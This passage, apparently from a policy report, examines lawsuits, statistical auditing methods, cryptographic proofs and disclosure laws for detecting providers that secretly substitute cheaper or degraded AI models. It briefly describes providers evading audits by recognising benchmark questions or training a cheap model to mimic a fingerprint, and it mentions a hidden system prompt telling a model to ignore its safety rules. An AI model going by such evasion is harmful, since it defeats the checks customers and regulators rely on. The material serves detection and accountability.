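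An arbitration clause can keep a case out of court by requiring customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, usually one at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld the use of such clauses to block class actions. An individual claim is seldom worth the effort for a subscriber who has lost $60.

Companies' terms differ on where customers can bring disputes. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by Kahn, send disputes exclusively to the courts of San Francisco, which is why its subscribers could file class actions there. OpenAI's 2024 terms required most disputes with US consumers to go to arbitration and barred class actions, unless the customer opted out within 30 days. But an arbitration clause may not protect every company connected with a product. When ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, Microsoft failed to force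 the claims into arbitration, though it got the antitrust claim dismissed, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

### What a company's records could reveal

Claude subscribers can see what percentage of their weekly limit they have used, but not how many hours, requests or units of text the limit allows. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* points out that Anthropic's business plans include detailed usage reports. A consumer who wants to know whether one plan gives 20 times as much as another has to buy both or rely on the company's claim.

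In discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, Kahn and Smith could ask for the exact weekly allowance on each plan since 2025, any tests of different wording on the sales page, and messages in which staff discussed complaints. Any messages in which employees warned that buyers would take "20x" to mean monthly use would be strong evidence that the misunderstanding was reasonable.

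Neither suit against Anthropic appears to allege that the company secretly answered with a different model, and no subscriber is known to have sued any AI company on that ground. The suits over Apple Intelligence concerned advertised features that Apple had not yet delivered. Subscribers suing over substitution would have the clearest promise to rely on if the screen named one model while another answered. The ChatGPT subscribers who recorded a mini model's name in data from OpenAI's servers would have better evidence than most, but OpenAI's arbitration clause may keep them from suing as a group.

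In such a case, discovery could produce logs showing, for every request, which model the subscriber asked for, which model answered, the reasoning effort, and the reason for any switch. Those logs could quickly settle what outsiders can only infer from the text of the answers. Internal estimates of how many subscribers would cancel if they knew about the switching would also help show that the model's identity was material.

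A plaintiff must usually survive a motion to dismiss before seeing much of this. Kahn could do so partly because Anthropic had emailed its customers the figures. Someone whose only evidence is a run of bad answers might not get that far. The company could also delete the logs as a matter of routine before it has reason to expect a lawsuit. Companies commonly get court orders that keep sensitive records confidential, and most class actions that survive dismissal end in settlement, so the subscribers' lawyers could learn which model answered each request without the subscribers ever finding out.

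## How outsiders can test which model is answering

Customers who can't see a company's logs can only examine the answers. A single answer proves almost nothing, but a few hundred can reveal much more, because each model's wording has statistical patterns.

### The question in statistical terms

For any prompt, a model can produce a huge number of answers, each with its own probability. Let P be these probabilities for the advertised model, and Q the probabilities for the service an auditor wants to test. If the service runs the advertised model in the standard way, P and Q are equal. The auditor can't observe P or Q directly, but can collect answers from the model and the service and calculate how likely the difference between the two samples would be if P and Q were equal.

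Such a test can flag an honest service (a false alarm) or miss a dishonest one. Statisticians usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and then look for the test with the most power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference.

A provider can make detection harder by replacing only some answers. If it sends a fraction ε of requests to a cheaper model with probabilities R, customers receive a mixture:

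Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

An honest provider has an ε of 0, and one that replaces every answer has an ε of 1. The closer ε is to 0, the more Q looks like P.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test that later researchers have used as a yardstick. It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts. In the main experiments, each prompt was a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue.
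2. For each prompt, the auditor collects about ten answers from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service.
3. The auditor compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or word fragment).
4. The auditor averages these counts for pairs of trusted answers, S(P,P), pairs of service answers, S(Q,Q), and mixed pairs, S(P,Q), and combines them into one number:

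D = S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2 × S(P,Q)

Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two service answers also match at 12, and a trusted answer and a service answer match at only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor repeats the calculation about 1,000 times using two sets of answers from the trusted copy. If fewer than 5% of those results are 6 or more, the service fails the test.

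With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written. It was much worse at telling 16-bit parameters from 32-bit ones. It always detected a switch to a different model, except within the Llama family. It told the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion version only 75% of the time, and a provider might well swap the larger for the smaller to save money.

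### Using each prompt only once

A provider might notice a customer who sends the same prompt ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoided this by sending the service 100 prompts from real conversations, each only once. They also generated 100 answers to each prompt on a trusted local copy of the model.

The local copy then scores every answer. At each position, it ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the auditor looks up the rank of the token that the answer actually used. An answer's score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks, so unusual wording gets a high score. The auditor then finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones:

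r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with an equal score) ÷ 100

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about ten of the 100 values should land in each tenth of the range. A different model usually makes them bunch up. To measure the bunching, the auditor sorts the n values from smallest to largest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

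W = 1/(12n) + the sum of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

If the values were evenly spaced, the i-th smallest would be (2i − 1)/(2n). A large W means the values are not evenly spaced.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every substitution rate from 0% to 100%. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, the average was between 39% and 64%. Against 8-bit versions, it was 5% to 13%, hardly better than the 5% false-alarm rate. The test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with averages of 86% to 90%.

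### Allowing for honest differences

Both of these tests compare a service with one reference copy of the model, but an honest provider may use a different temperature, discourage the model from repeating words, or add its own system prompt. *API-TAIL*, which TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, compares a service with a range of settings that an honest provider might use.

The method relies on surprisal, a measure of how improbable a token was according to the claimed model. The auditor needs a local copy of that model but only one answer per prompt from the service. For each answer, the auditor calculates:

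z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation

An ordinary answer has a z near 0. Legitimate settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the auditor recalculates the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that makes them add up to nearly zero. This cancels most of the shared shift. The auditor then counts the answers that still have a z above 3, which another model may have written.

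To set the limit for a suspicious count, the auditor runs the local copy under 16 to 19 honest settings. For each setting, the auditor finds a count that honest batches exceed no more than 5% of the time. The highest of these counts becomes the limit. In the main experiments, the limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

The researchers tried this test on 26 services that appeared to run Qwen or Gemma models honestly, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They then mixed genuine answers with answers from cheaper or older models to measure how often the test detected substitution. With 200 answers and a 10% substitution rate, it did so at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same Qwen model. The test caught it only 33% of the time in one set of short answers, and almost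 never in long answers from the developer's own platform, even with 400 of them.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. The company also adapted the two older tests to allow for the same honest settings, and neither detected 10% substitution in 200 short answers. An independent repeat would be valuable because the company was comparing its own method with its rivals'. The mixtures were also artificial, with requests diverted at random, whereas a real provider might choose which ones to divert.

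### Which methods miss which substitutions

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to fool several methods, mainly with 8-bit quantisation and random mixing.

| Method | What it can detect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that learns each model's style | A different model, with about 98% accuracy in earlier research | 8-bit versions, where accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing |
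| Benchmark scores | A clearly weaker model | 8-bit versions, and providers that recognise the questions |
| The test by Gao and colleagues | Some complete switches to an 8-bit version of a large model | 8-bit versions of small models, and mixtures with only 20% substitution |
| Comparing the text word for word at temperature 0 | Nothing reliably | Honest services, because their answers never exactly matched a local copy's |
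| Comparing the probabilities of individual tokens | 8-bit versions and small version changes | Services that don't reveal the probabilities |

Asking the model its name also failed, partly because quantisation doesn't change the answer.

Quantisation can have little effect on a benchmark score. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version did better. Even a switch to a different model can be hard to detect if the test is poorly chosen. *Real Money, Fake Models* found that GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% on GPQA and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 42.9%. The gap was much wider on competition mathematics, where they scored 14.4% and 3.3%.

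The studies disagree about how well tests can detect 8-bit versions of a model. Gao and colleagues detected them well in simulations, but Cai and colleagues, using the same kind of test on small models, detected them less than 20% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also mostly missed them. A pass is therefore not good evidence that a provider has avoided 8-bit quantisation.

### What audits of real services found

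In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each service with Meta's 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the same model, and flagged the 11 that differed from both. At the time, only two of the nine companies providing the services had disclosed changes that could affect a model's answers. One author had co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues disclosed this in the paper and said the company did not see the results before publication.

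Every Perplexity service failed the test. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity may have swapped the model, or it may have run the same model at a lower temperature, which could explain why its answers were unusually similar to one another.

Zhu and colleagues found a clearer example of an innocent difference. The older test flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they put the space back, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

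*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared pairs of providers that sold the same open-weight model and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 cases. Such differences are therefore normal and, on their own, weak evidence of cheating.

The results for resellers of closed models are more worrying. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways, which sell access to several developers' models through one account. They trained classifiers on answers from the developers' official APIs, then sent each gateway 55 questions five times per model. The classifier recognised 97% of official GPT-5 answers. At five of the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, the figure was between 89% and 97%, but at the other four it was 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%.

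If no other model's answers passed for GPT-5, the 13% figure would mean that other models had written about 87% of that gateway's answers. But a different reasoning setting could also lower the figure, and Lin and colleagues couldn't tell from outside which was the cause. One gateway charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied. The researchers partly hid the gateways' names, so customers can't easily use the results to avoid the bad ones.

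*Real Money, Fake Models* examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models in places where the developers don't sell it. The researchers found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested three in detail, with eight models from each. They used a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and matches its answers to the closest model in a library of known ones.

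Eleven of the 24 services (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised. In a check on services whose models were known, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-flag rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false mismatch on average. But the check covered only three honest services and three kinds of substitution, so the error rate could be higher for others.

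Four of the 11 matches pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had requested, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini. For these, careless labelling or an error by the tool seems more likely than fraud. The other seven pointed to smaller, older or non-reasoning models and deserve more suspicion, because the substitution could cut costs.

A service can also match the right model and still perform worse than the official version. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning.

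### Detecting a small share of substituted answers

Suppose an auditor has a detector that flags 60% of answers from the substitute model and 5% of genuine ones. No single flag proves anything, but a service that substitutes some answers will have too many. If the substitution rate is ε, the expected share of flagged answers is:

p = (1 − ε) × 0.05 + ε × 0.60

For an honest service, p is 5%. At 10% substitution it rises to 10.5%, and at 2% substitution to only 6.1%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the provider. A standard approximation gives the number of answers needed:

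n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the honest rate and p₁ is the rate under substitution. The number 1.645 sets the false-alarm risk at 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. The two cases work out as follows:

- **10% substitution:** (1.645 × 0.2179 + 0.842 × 0.3066) ÷ 0.055 = 11.21, and 11.21² is about 126.
- **2% substitution:** (1.645 × 0.2179 + 0.842 × 0.2393) ÷ 0.011 = 50.90, and 50.90² is about 2,591.

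| | 10% substitution | 2% substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Answers needed | 126 | 2,591 |
| Flags expected from an honest service | 6 | 130 |
| Flags needed to accuse the provider | 11 | 148 |
| Flags expected from the dishonest service | 13 | 158 |

The substitution rate, ε, is five times lower in the second case, but the auditor needs about 20 times as many answers. The excess of flags shrinks in proportion to ε, while the random variation in genuine answers hardly changes, so the number of answers needed grows roughly with 1/ε².

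The task would be far easier with a detector that never flagged genuine answers, because a single flag would be enough to show substitution. The auditor would then need only 27 answers to detect 10% substitution and 134 to detect 2%, a number that grows with 1/ε. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, real pairs of models range between these two patterns, depending on how often the substitute writes something the genuine model almost never would.

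That paper's own method is to ask a service for random numbers or strings, because each model's attempts at randomness are biased in different ways. With 80 answers and a 30% substitution rate, the method detected substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. These results cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models tested. The models in the other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related.

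The auditor can also estimate the substitution rate from the share of answers flagged. In the worked example, the auditor subtracts 0.05 from that share and divides the result by 0.55. If 14 of 126 answers are flagged, the estimate is 11%, but the 95% range runs from about 1% to 21%, so a court calculating refunds would want a much larger sample.

Collecting more answers cannot correct a wrong assumption about how often the detector flags honest services. If an unusual but honest setting raises the rate of false flags from 5% to 6.1%, the result looks the same as if the service had used a substitute model for 2% of its answers.

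### Why outside tests can mislead

*API-TAIL* shows that a test's results can depend heavily on which settings it counts as honest. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, their test flagged the Qwen developer's own service up to 27% of the time. With those settings included, it still flagged one provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. That provider openly adds its own system prompt and may have been running exactly the model it advertised.

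A dishonest provider may also recognise an audit and behave well while it lasts. Cai and colleagues point out that it can store correct answers to well-known benchmark questions or send those questions to the genuine model. Auditors can make an audit harder to recognise by using prompts from ordinary conversations instead of exam questions, working through normal paid accounts, and spreading their requests over several weeks. A provider could also train a cheap model to imitate an expensive one's fingerprint. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports that researchers have shown this is possible.

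Outsiders can't run their own copies of closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, so the two methods that score each answer's tokens don't work for these models. An auditor can still test a reseller by collecting reference answers from the developer's official API. But if the suspect is OpenAI or Anthropic, that company also supplies the reference answers.

An auditor could compare ChatGPT's answers with those from OpenAI's API, but the app's hidden instructions would make them differ even if the model were the same. Comparing this month's answers with last month's can show that something changed, but not which model is answering now. For ChatGPT, the model names that subscribers found in OpenAI's server data are better evidence than any test of the text, though they depend on OpenAI labelling its answers correctly.

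Most of these tests also do little to detect a cut in reasoning effort. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* excludes such cuts from its audit on the grounds that a gateway gains nothing from them if it charges by the token. But a company that sells a $200 monthly subscription saves money on every token the model doesn't generate. An auditor could better detect these cuts by regularly giving the model the same set of hard problems and tracking the accuracy and length of its answers.

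### Proof from the provider

A provider could avoid much of this uncertainty by proving which model it ran. One way is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip whose contents the chip's operator cannot read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software or the model's parameters, and signs it with a key that traces to the manufacturer. The customer then checks the signature and compares the hash with one the model's developer has published.

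Cai and colleagues measured the cost in 2025 by running Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip:

| Measurement | Simultaneous requests | Normal | Protected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

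A busy provider would care most about the last row, and a 3% loss seems small in return for proof. But the test used a small model on one chip, and the loss could be quite different for a large model spread across many chips.

Attestation proves that particular software and parameters were running on a protected chip, provided the manufacturer is honest and nobody has broken the chip's security. It covers the system prompt and reasoning effort only if the attested software keeps them fixed. The customer's connection must also end inside the protected area. Otherwise, the provider could show a valid certificate for one machine and send the question to another.

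The second option is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that reveals nothing beyond the fact it establishes. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those parameters produced the answer from the customer's input. The customer doesn't have to trust the provider or a chip manufacturer.

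These proofs take an enormous amount of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. A language model makes a separate prediction for each token, so at that speed a 500-token answer would take about two weeks. Researchers have since designed proof systems for language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large models as substantial.

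A provider could commit to all its answers in advance, then prove only a few that an auditor picks at random. Because each proof would be conclusive, 16 proofs would give an 80% chance of detecting substitution if it affected 10% of answers, and 80 proofs would give the same chance if it affected 2%, compared with the 126 and 2,591 answers needed in the worked example.

Neither kind of proof shows that a model is good, or even that its name is accurate. A hash proves only that the parameters match the ones the developer registered. To link an advertised benchmark score to those parameters, the developer would have to show that it ran the benchmark on them with the same settings.

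Developers could help customers of resellers by signing each answer together with the name of the model that wrote it. Resellers could pass the signature on but couldn't forge it, so a missing or invalid signature would be a warning. Customers would still have to trust the developer to name the right model.

### What the evidence could establish in an enforcement case

A statistical test can give the FTC strong evidence that a service did not behave like the model it advertised. A fingerprint match can add evidence of which model answered instead. *Real Money, Fake Models* cautions that such a match does not prove which model answered or what the seller intended, though Section 5 of the FTC Act does not require proof of intent.

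Investigators who test many companies also need to allow for false alarms. Suppose the FTC tests 100 resellers, ten of which are substituting models, with a test that catches 80% of dishonest resellers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It can expect to flag eight dishonest resellers and four or five honest ones, so more than a third of those flagged would be honest. Retesting the flagged resellers with new prompts would leave about six dishonest ones and probably no honest ones if the false alarms came from chance, but an honest reseller flagged because of an unusual system prompt would fail again.

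A company accused on this evidence would probably blame its settings, its hardware or a temporary fault. The FTC could weaken that defence by comparing the company's service with several legitimate configurations of the advertised model, as *API-TAIL* does, and by showing that the answers match a particular cheaper model. It should also keep the full answers, dates and account details, because the company can change models before the case begins.

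The sellers with the worst results may be the hardest to pursue. Of the 17 shadow APIs, 15 were run by individuals who had not clearly identified themselves, and four had shut down by the time the paper was finished. A US regulator might win an order against such a seller but have nobody to enforce it against.

Against an established company, a failed test would be most useful as grounds for demanding its logs. Investigators would know from the result which dates, accounts and models to ask about. A subscriber could use the same result to make a lawsuit plausible enough to reach discovery.

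## Laws that require disclosure about AI models

Subscribers would have much less need for statistical tests or lawsuits if companies had to name the model behind each answer. Several laws now require AI companies to disclose something about their models, but most of them address other problems, such as fake images and people mistaking a chatbot for a human.

| Law | Who gets the information | What they learn |
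|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People who use an AI system or see its output | That it is AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Regulators and businesses that build on a model, with a summary for the public | The model's design, abilities, limits and training data |
| California's SB 53 | The public | The model's intended uses and, from the largest developers, its catastrophic risks |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | What kinds of data trained the system |
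| California's SB 942 | Anyone who checks a generated image, video or sound recording | The name and version of the system that made it |
| China's filing rules | Users of an app | The name of the registered model behind it |

### That a chatbot is not a person

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, took effect on August 2, 2026. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires a company that provides a chatbot to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI. The company can skip the notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

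The notice must convey that the chatbot is not human, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The phrase "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) does not satisfy the rule on its own, because it names a technology without explaining what that means for the user. By that standard, labelling a chatbot only "Powered by GPT-6" might break the rule. The label "You are talking to an AI" would comply, even though it names no model.

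A chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when a user asks about its nature. The non-binding guidelines do not extend this duty to questions about which model it is. Professional developers are among the customers who care most about the model's name, but the guidelines treat the use of AI as obvious in coding assistants available only to them, since no developer expects a human to reply.

Article 50 also requires companies to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them as AI-made. The mark must show that AI made the content, but it doesn't have to identify the model. Computer code is exempt, and systems already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

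Several US states, including California, New York, Utah and Maine, have similar laws on chatbots. California's SB 243 covers "companion chatbots" and adds safety and reporting duties (Mayer Brown, 2025). The operator must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and must remind users it knows to be minors of this at least every three hours. An operator could meet all these requirements without telling anyone when it changes the model.

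### What businesses learn about the models they build on

Businesses that build products on a model get more detail. Article 53 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The developer must give companies that plan to build on its model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations", according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include:

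- the tasks the model is meant for
- its release date
- its architecture and number of parameters
- its licence
- the type and source of its training data

The developer may still protect its trade secrets. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from this duty if their licence is free and open enough and the model does not pose what the act calls systemic risks.

Cursor could use Article 53 to get documents about Claude from Anthropic, but a programmer who subscribes to Cursor could not, and the article does not require Cursor to pass them on. The documents also describe a model in general, so even Cursor could not use them to find out which model had answered a particular request.

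If a developer supplied a different model from the one described in its documents, a business customer could argue that the documents were wrong. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets such businesses report suspected violations. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August. No public decision appears to have tested whether secretly substituting a model would violate them.

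Article 53 of the EU AI Act may reveal more about where a model came from, because it requires every developer of a general-purpose model, including an open-weight one, to publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's template for the summary includes a field for naming any earlier model that the developer modified. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model counts as the developer of a new one if the changes took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Cursor says its own training of Composer 2 took about three times as much computation as training the Kimi base model did. If the rule applies to Composer 2, Cursor should have to name Kimi in its public summary, though few subscribers would think to look there.

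### Safety and training information for the public

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take an enormous amount of computation to train. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the act specifies.

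A developer can meet these publication duties with a system card, according to Counsel Stack. The duties apply when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so the developer does not have to publish anything when a router sends a subscriber's question to an older model.

SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

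This ban could apply to some claims about switching models. Suppose a developer announced that it sent dangerous biology requests to a less capable model, but knew that the filter for redirecting them was switched off. That would be a false statement about how it managed a catastrophic risk. A developer that secretly used a cheap model for tax questions would not break the ban, because that substitution has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

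California's ban on false statements applies to frontier developers of any size, but *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) penalizes only "large" ones. The penalties are up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them.

Another California law, AB 2013, has since January 2026 required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. The summary must identify the sources or owners of the data and disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. A company that substantially changes someone else's model through fine-tuning must also publish one.

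Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data, meaning data generated by AI. A buyer who suspects that a model was trained on Claude's answers could therefore find out whether the developer used AI-generated data, but the developer would not have to name Claude as the source.

### The nearest rules to a model label

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, comes closest to requiring a model label in the United States. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. A later bill, AB 853, delayed its start from January to August 2, 2026.

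The California AI Transparency Act requires a covered company to put hidden data in each image, video or sound recording its system generates. The data must give the company's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier, according to Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*. The company must do this only as far as is technically feasible and reasonable, and it can supply the details through a link to a permanent website. It must also provide a free tool that reads the data. The user decides whether to add a visible label, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

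The rule does not apply to text. The act's definition of a generative AI system mentions text, but the legislature removed the word from the parts that impose duties, as LexBlog points out. A company therefore doesn't have to identify the system that wrote a chatbot's answer about whether a medicine is safe, although users can check which system made a picture.

A technical reason to treat text differently is that it usually loses hidden data when someone copies it, while an image file can carry such data wherever it goes. But a company can still show the model's name next to an answer in its own app.

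SB 942 also requires a company that licenses its system to others to make them preserve the system's ability to add the hidden data. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A similar rule for text could have helped Cursor's users, who had to check their billing records to learn that Opus had answered instead of Fable. AB 853 will also require large online platforms to show people the hidden data, including the system's name, from 2027 (CalMatters, *AB 853*, 2025).

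The word "system" may leave a loophole. A company might take it to mean the app, record "Picture App 3.0" in every file, and change the underlying model without changing the version number. The act defines a system partly by its training data, which suggests that the word means the model, but a regulator or court may have to decide.

China has a disclosure rule that does cover text. Companies there must register public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China said in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that apps already on the market must display the name and registration number of the registered model they use, either in a prominent place or on the product details page. By the end of October, the agency had approved filings for 1,245 services. Local offices had registered another 955 apps or features that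 use an approved model through an API or similar connection.

The registration number makes the name more useful because a company can't just make up an impressive name for another company's model. But the rule applies to the product as a whole, not to each answer. If Anthropic's allegation about Kimi is true, Moonshot could have displayed its own registered model while some answers came from Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China.

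In the EU and the United States, no law in force and no pending bill appears to require a company to tell a consumer which model wrote a particular text answer.

### When a European subscription gets worse

General consumer law gives EU subscribers some protection that the AI laws do not. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics. An omission breaks the rule if the average consumer needs the information and leaving it out is likely to affect a decision, such as whether to buy. The Consumer Rights Directive also requires sellers to describe the main characteristics before a contract binds the customer.

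The Commission's guidelines apply both directives to subscription chatbots and conclude that a service's use of AI may be an essential characteristic, but they do not discuss which model the service uses. If a company charges more for a plan because it includes a better model, the model is almost certainly a main characteristic of that plan. A small shop whose free chatbot answers questions about opening hours could reasonably argue that the chatbot's model is not a main characteristic.

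These rules are stricter than the FTC's, which do not treat a pure omission as deceptive. In the EU, a company that sells "an AI writing assistant" without naming the model could be breaking the law if buyers need that information to make an informed choice.

The Digital Content Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), covers changes after the sale. Under Article 19, a company may change a continuing digital service beyond what is necessary to keep it as promised only if it meets these conditions:

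1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The consumer pays nothing extra.
3. The company explains the change clearly.
4. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company gives reasonable advance notice, in a form the consumer can keep, of the change and of the right to leave.

The consumer then has 30 days to end the contract free of charge, counting from the notice or the change, whichever is later. The consumer doesn't have this right if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still works as promised. *Directive (EU) 2019/770* fully harmonises the rules on changes across the EU, so national governments can't make them stricter or looser.

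Suppose a subscriber in Germany pays €240 for a year of Model X Pro, and after three months the company replaces the model with a much weaker one. A clause allowing changes "at our discretion" would not justify the replacement, because it gives no reason. A clause that mentioned a shortage of computing power might, since the directive's introduction gives a growing number of users as an example of a valid reason. The subscriber could still leave and recover €180 for the remaining nine months. A monthly subscriber would gain much less from this right.

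The parties would probably argue most about whether the harm was minor. Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's answers lasted four days and lowered one test score by 3%, so a court might well call that minor. Replacing a company's best model with its smallest for the rest of the year would be much harder to defend.

OpenAI's cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI could argue that most people preferred the faster answers. But if the harm was more than minor, its public release notes were probably inadequate, because they didn't describe the cut until weeks after it happened. The directive also requires the company to notify each customer personally in a form the customer can store, such as an email.

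Some model switches are part of the service rather than changes to it. If the contract clearly states that a subscriber will get a smaller model after 160 messages, the company can make that switch without giving notice each time. It is less clear that a statement such as "may continue with another available model" prepares a buyer for a much weaker model.

A company that secretly sent 30% of requests to a smaller model could not rely on Article 19, because it would have given no notice. If the contract promised Model X Pro for every answer, the subscriber could demand that model and, if the company did not provide it, demand a lower price or end the contract.

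The directive also makes such a claim easier to prove, because the company generally has to show that a continuing service matched the contract. The subscriber would still need some sign of a fault, such as a mini model's name in the server data, but the company would then need its logs to defend itself.

The directive protects only consumers, so a company that buys subscriptions for its staff must rely on its contract and on national business law.

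### A notice that names the served model

A law could require a short notice with each answer. If a subscriber to Model X Pro had used up a weekly allowance, the full record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Requested model | Model X Pro |
| Served model | Model X Mini |
| Version date | November 3, 2026 |
| Reasoning setting | Low (High requested) |
| Reason for the switch | Weekly limit reached. Pro returns on Thursday. |

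The app could put the served model's name beside each answer, with a more noticeable message when the served model differed from the requested model or setting. The full record could be one click away. If the user had chosen automatic routing, the first field would read "Automatic".

The version date would show when a model had changed but kept the same name. When OpenAI improved GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats but not for Codex, the two products would have shown different dates. To be useful, the date would have to change whenever the company altered the parameters, the system prompt or the amount of thinking at a given setting. Otherwise, a company could reduce the computation used at the "High" setting without updating the notice.

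The rule would also have to cover deliberate limits on the requested model. Under Anthropic's first policy for Fable 5, a label reading "Served model: Fable 5" would have been accurate but of little use to a researcher whose answer Anthropic had weakened. The last field should therefore include the reason for any restriction or switch.

Companies already record much of this information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return the model's name with each answer from their APIs. In OpenAI's API, a developer who requests a general name such as "gpt-4o" can get back a dated one such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", and can see how many reasoning tokens a model used. ChatGPT's servers seem to send similar data to subscribers' browsers. An established company could display this data at little cost.

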